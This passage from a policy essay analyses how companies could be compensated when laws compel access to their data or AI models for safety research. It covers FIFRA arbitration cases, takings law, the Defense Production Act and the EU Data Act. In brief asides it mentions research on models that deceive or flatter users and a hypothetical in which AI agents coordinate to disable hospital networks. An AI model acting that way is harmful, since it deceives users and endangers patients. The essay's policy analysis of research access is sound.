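If the companies haven't agreed on a price or a way of settling one within 90 days of the offer, either can start binding arbitration. They split the arbitrator's fee equally, and a court can overturn the decision only for fraud or other misconduct. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a newcomer that refuses, or doesn't pay, loses its registration. The EPA registers the newcomer's product without waiting for the price to be settled, so the data owner can't keep a competitor off the market by stalling.

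Griffin, for example, cited 118 of Cheminova's studies to register products containing the insecticide malathion, and began selling them in 1998. Arbitration over payment took about 18 months, with 11 days of hearings and 16 witnesses. In June 2001 the panel ordered Griffin to pay $13.26 million plus interest. Griffin argued that no court could make it pay, because FIFRA's stated penalty is the loss of the registration. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, partly because cancelling the registration would still have left Griffin with three years of sales based on data it hadn't paid for.

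Griffin had therefore committed to paying before it knew the price. *Think Before You Cite*, by the law firm Taft, warns applicants about this.

### How arbitrators divide the cost

FIFRA doesn't tell arbitrators how to calculate the payment. Suppose a study cost $6 million and three firms, including the one that commissioned it, will share the bill. The newcomer expects to have 10% of the market. An equal split would charge it

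$6 million / 3 = $2 million,

while a split by market share would charge it

$6 million × 10% = $0.6 million.

There are precedents for splitting data costs equally and for splitting them by market share. The Cheminova panel divided the costs almost equally because both companies had the same opportunity to sell malathion, even though Griffin's market share was smaller. Drexel and Syngenta split the cost of Syngenta's data on the weedkiller atrazine by market share, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. A market-share split makes it easier for small firms to enter, but the companies have to forecast sales or keep adjusting the bill.

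Some arbitrators have gone well beyond sharing costs. In 1983 PPG had to pay Stauffer for relying on its tests of butylate, a weedkiller for corn. The arbitrators put the cost of the tests at $2.93 million and charged PPG half, or $1.465 million. They then added a royalty of 15 cents on every pound that PPG sold for ten years, because Stauffer's data had let PPG start selling about five years earlier. They expected sales of 47.25 million pounds in the first five years. If sales in the next five were similar, the royalty would come to

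2 × 47.25 million × $0.15 = $14.2 million

before inflation. PPG would pay more than five times what all the tests had cost.

Coil (1986), in *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, argued that this defeated the law's purpose of helping competitors enter the market, because a newcomer gains little if it must pay for all the delay it avoided. But when Congress amended the law in 1978, it removed the words "reasonable" and "for producing the test data" from the compensation passage. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators. The EPA had tried and failed to devise one, and one of its officials had told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it".

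The court's reading fits the wording better, but Coil's is better policy. If lawmakers drafting a similar law for AI want researchers to pay only a share of the costs, they should say so in the law.

A FIFRA-style rule would let a safety researcher start work at once and argue about the price later. Griffin could expect to pay its bill out of malathion sales, but a finding about a model's deceptiveness brings in no money. Few nonprofits could risk a charge that might be $15,000 or $15 million, so the law would need to cap the price or have a public fund pay it. The law would also need a different penalty for researchers who don't pay, since they have no product registration to lose.

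A second FIFRA mechanism may suit researchers better. Since 1978 the EPA has been able to disclose health, safety and environmental data to members of the public, even if the data contains trade secrets. It generally can't reveal manufacturing processes, and it needs the owner's consent before giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Outside scientists can therefore check a company's tests without paying for them, while a competitor that wants to use the tests commercially still has to pay. An AI law could make the same distinction, though it would have to withhold test results that explain how to cause harm.

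### When the government must pay for secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto claimed that the EPA was taking its property by using and disclosing its data. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property if state law treats them as such. Whether the government had taken them depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

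| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for trade secrets | Possibly, if arbitration didn't make up for the data's lost market value |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and payment | No |

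From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms but still submitted data because it wanted to sell pesticides. It objected that registration required it to give up property. The court replied that the government may regulate pesticide sales and that these conditions were rationally related to a legitimate aim.

Even when there is a taking, the owner can usually only sue for money. The court refused to block the EPA's programme. It didn't matter that Monsanto's competitors would benefit most, because Congress could reasonably want to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market faster.

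A law that opened future AI models to examiners on terms announced in advance would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered existing models. The government would face the most legal risk if it promised a developer secrecy in return for access and then published what it learned, because the developer could argue that it was in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978.

One weakness in the comparison is that Monsanto got permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data, whereas American developers don't need permission to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for a share of their crop, and refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special benefit like a pesticide permit. A court would have to decide whether frontier models are more like pesticides or raisins.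 The danger they pose is a reason to treat them like pesticides, but that argument would be much stronger if the law required developers to have a licence to release them.

xAI is already testing these arguments against a Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. This could help xAI, since it had no notice of the duty when it built its earlier models. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also singles out this point as worth watching.

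But xAI must first show that the summaries would reveal valuable secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent difficulty. In March 2026 a federal judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly and was unlikely to win on this claim, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

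Sokhansanj notes that a law carries less risk of a takings claim if it has companies report to a regulator or lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish. The same reasoning applies to confidential access for researchers. In Monsanto's case, the court said that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. A researcher who studies a model's activations, keeps them confidential and doesn't build a rival model leaves most of that advantage intact.

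### When the government must pay for visits

Laws that send people onto a company's premises raise a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a Californian regulation took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The visits were temporary, but the regulation still counted as a taking because it removed the owners' right to keep people out. The court didn't need to consider what the farmers had expected or how much they had lost.

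The court made an exception for most government health and safety inspections. The government can require a company to accept reasonable inspections in return for a permit, licence or registration. The court's examples included inspections of pesticides, medicines and nuclear materials.

A law that licensed frontier developers and sent government inspectors into their offices would probably fit this exception. A law that let any qualified academic work in OpenAI's offices for four months would look more like the organisers' visits, particularly if OpenAI needed no licence. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by having a public agency appoint the academics as inspectors for a defined safety purpose.

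How *Cedar Point* applies to remote access is less clear. A researcher who queries a model over the internet doesn't enter anyone's land, though her queries use the developer's chips. Sokhansanj reports that xAI claims both an automatic taking of its information and one based on its expectations. If courts accepted the claim of an automatic taking, many more disclosure laws would require payment.

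A taking doesn't have to be expensive, however. The owner is normally entitled to the value of what it lost, which may be very little if researchers are just given a desk and a visitor's badge. If model weights leaked, the government could owe billions. Limiting what researchers can copy therefore improves security and reduces what the government might have to pay.

### The Defense Production Act

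The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes three powers that could apply to AI.

The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and regularly does. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate goods and services on conditions the president sets. Officials used allocation to ration metals such as copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. These broader powers remain largely untested in court. The government can also demand information. President Biden used this power in a since-rescinded executive order to make AI companies report on their training activities, tests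 and model weights.

A priority order saves the government time more than money. Companies can normally reject the order if the buyer won't meet their regular terms of sale or payment, and federal regulations forbid them to charge more than they would for a comparable ordinary order. In early 2026, when H100 chips were sold out, a priority order could have secured 2,688 GPU-hours for the government's testing centre, but the government would still have paid the usual rental price, about $7,400.

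Government safety tests could benefit from this, especially tests of whether a model can attack military networks. A university researcher studying why chatbots flatter their users has a much weaker connection to national defence and can't issue the order herself.

In 2026 the government threatened to use the Act to override an AI developer's safeguards. Anthropic had refused to allow uses of its model in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to grant the military unfettered access to the model. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it tailor the model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) gives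 a similar account.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Threatens Defense Production Act on AI Companies*. It does not appear to have issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the Act could force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms.

Rozenshtein thinks the answer would depend on whether the government asked for an existing product or a new one. By default, companies can reject priority orders for items they don't supply. The government could argue that Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Rozenshtein finds both arguments plausible but gives the government a slight advantage because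 the wording on allocation is so broad. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend and might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

The same distinction would matter if the government used the Act for safety testing. Priority access to the public version of Claude would be straightforward. A version without refusal training is harder to classify, because developers make such versions for testers but don't sell them.

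The Act is a poor foundation for a research programme. A president who can use it to demand tests can also use it to demand that developers remove safeguards. When Rozenshtein wrote, its latest extension ran only through September 2026, so any use after that depends on whether Congress renewed it. But Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat to use the Act can change a company's behaviour without a formal order.

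### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more specific about payment. Chapter V lets public bodies, including the European Commission, demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need", and the price depends on the reason for the need.

| | To respond to a public emergency | For another public task |
|---|---|---|
| What the public body must show | It can't get the data quickly and effectively in another way | The law gives it a specific task, such as official statistics, that it can't do without the data, and it has tried other means, including buying the data |
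| Personal data | Allowed if other data isn't enough | Not allowed |
| Payment | Free, except from very small and small companies | Costs plus a reasonable margin |
| Time to refuse or ask for changes | 5 working days | 30 working days |

The costs can include removing personal details and converting the data into a usable form. The margin pays the company something beyond its costs without letting it charge whatever the data is worth to the public body. For official statistics, however, the company gets nothing if national law doesn't allow statisticians to buy data.

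Researchers can't request data under Chapter V, but a public body that obtains data through a request can share it with them for research compatible with the request's original purpose. The researchers must work on a non-profit basis or for a public-interest mission, free of significant commercial influence, and the public body must tell the company who will receive the data.

The Act's definition of a public emergency includes a major cybersecurity incident. Suppose AI agents disabled hospital networks across a country and the government declared an emergency. A public body could demand the developer's logs free of charge to help stop the attack, and then share them with a university team studying how the agents coordinated. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation to do similar work after the attack on Hugging Face.

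Chapter V is of little use for studying everyday risks, because most chatbot conversations contain personal data, which a public body can demand under the chapter only in an emergency. The chapter covers only data, so a public body can't use it to obtain computing time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the chapter to public emergencies, as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

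### What a lawsuit can open

Courts can order disclosure on a scale that few researchers could negotiate. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the New York Times and other copyright plaintiffs. OpenAI had wanted to search the conversations and provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

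That is 400 times as many conversations as the psychologist in the earlier example requested under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI received no fee for them, because in American lawsuits the side holding the records normally pays to produce them.

The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can examine the conversations only for the lawsuit, under a protective order that restricts how they use them. A psychologist studying how ChatGPT responds to people in distress couldn't ask for a copy. If the plaintiffs hired her as an expert, she could look for evidence that ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles, but she couldn't publish a separate study of self-harm from the conversations. The public may see some of the evidence if a party uses it in open court, though the lawyers will choose what helps their case.

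### Choosing a measure of payment

These laws use, or could lead to, four different measures of what a holder should receive. To compare them, suppose a law required a developer to run an outside researcher's experiment on the internals of a closed model. The experiment takes 2,688 GPU-hours and 100 hours of staff time at $150 an hour. The developer has spent $3 million on a secure facility that will serve 30 such projects, and the experiment delays a product by one day, which costs $5 million in profit. (Apart from the rental price of the chips, these figures are invented.)

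| Measure | Calculation | Payment | Closest legal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | Staff time, if the chips would have been idle | $15,000 plus electricity | EU Data Act, which adds a margin |
| Market price | Staff time plus chips at $2.74 an hour | $22,365 | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Shared cost | One-thirtieth of the facility, plus staff time | $115,000 plus electricity | Cost sharing under FIFRA |
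| Lost profit | One day's delay | $5 million | The royalty that PPG paid Stauffer, though it was based on PPG's sales |

Setting the payment at marginal cost makes the most research affordable, but it contributes nothing towards the cost of the facility, so the developer has a reason to build the cheapest one that satisfies the law. If the chips would otherwise have served customers, marginal cost also includes the lost income, which brings it closer to the market price. No market price exists for access to a closed model's activations.

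Sharing costs is fair when everyone needs the same thing. Pesticide companies all need safety tests to register a product, and researchers may all need a secure facility. Charging researchers a share of the cost of training the model would make no sense, because the developer would have spent that money anyway to have a model to sell.

Lost profit is the hardest measure of compensation to check and the easiest to inflate. It can also include losses that nobody should compensate. If a researcher correctly reports that a model deceives its users and customers leave, the developer loses income that depended on customers not knowing about the defect. Compensation for such losses would be highest for the most alarming findings. A developer has a much better claim if the researcher leaks a trade secret.

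A sensible law would therefore entitle developers to their costs plus a modest margin, including a share of the cost of any facility they had to build, and deal with leaks separately. In the United States, the developer could still sue for more if a court found a taking. The regulator should also publish standard rates for staff and computing time to help avoid arbitration, because a case like Cheminova's, with 11 days of hearings, would cost far more than a $15,000 experiment.
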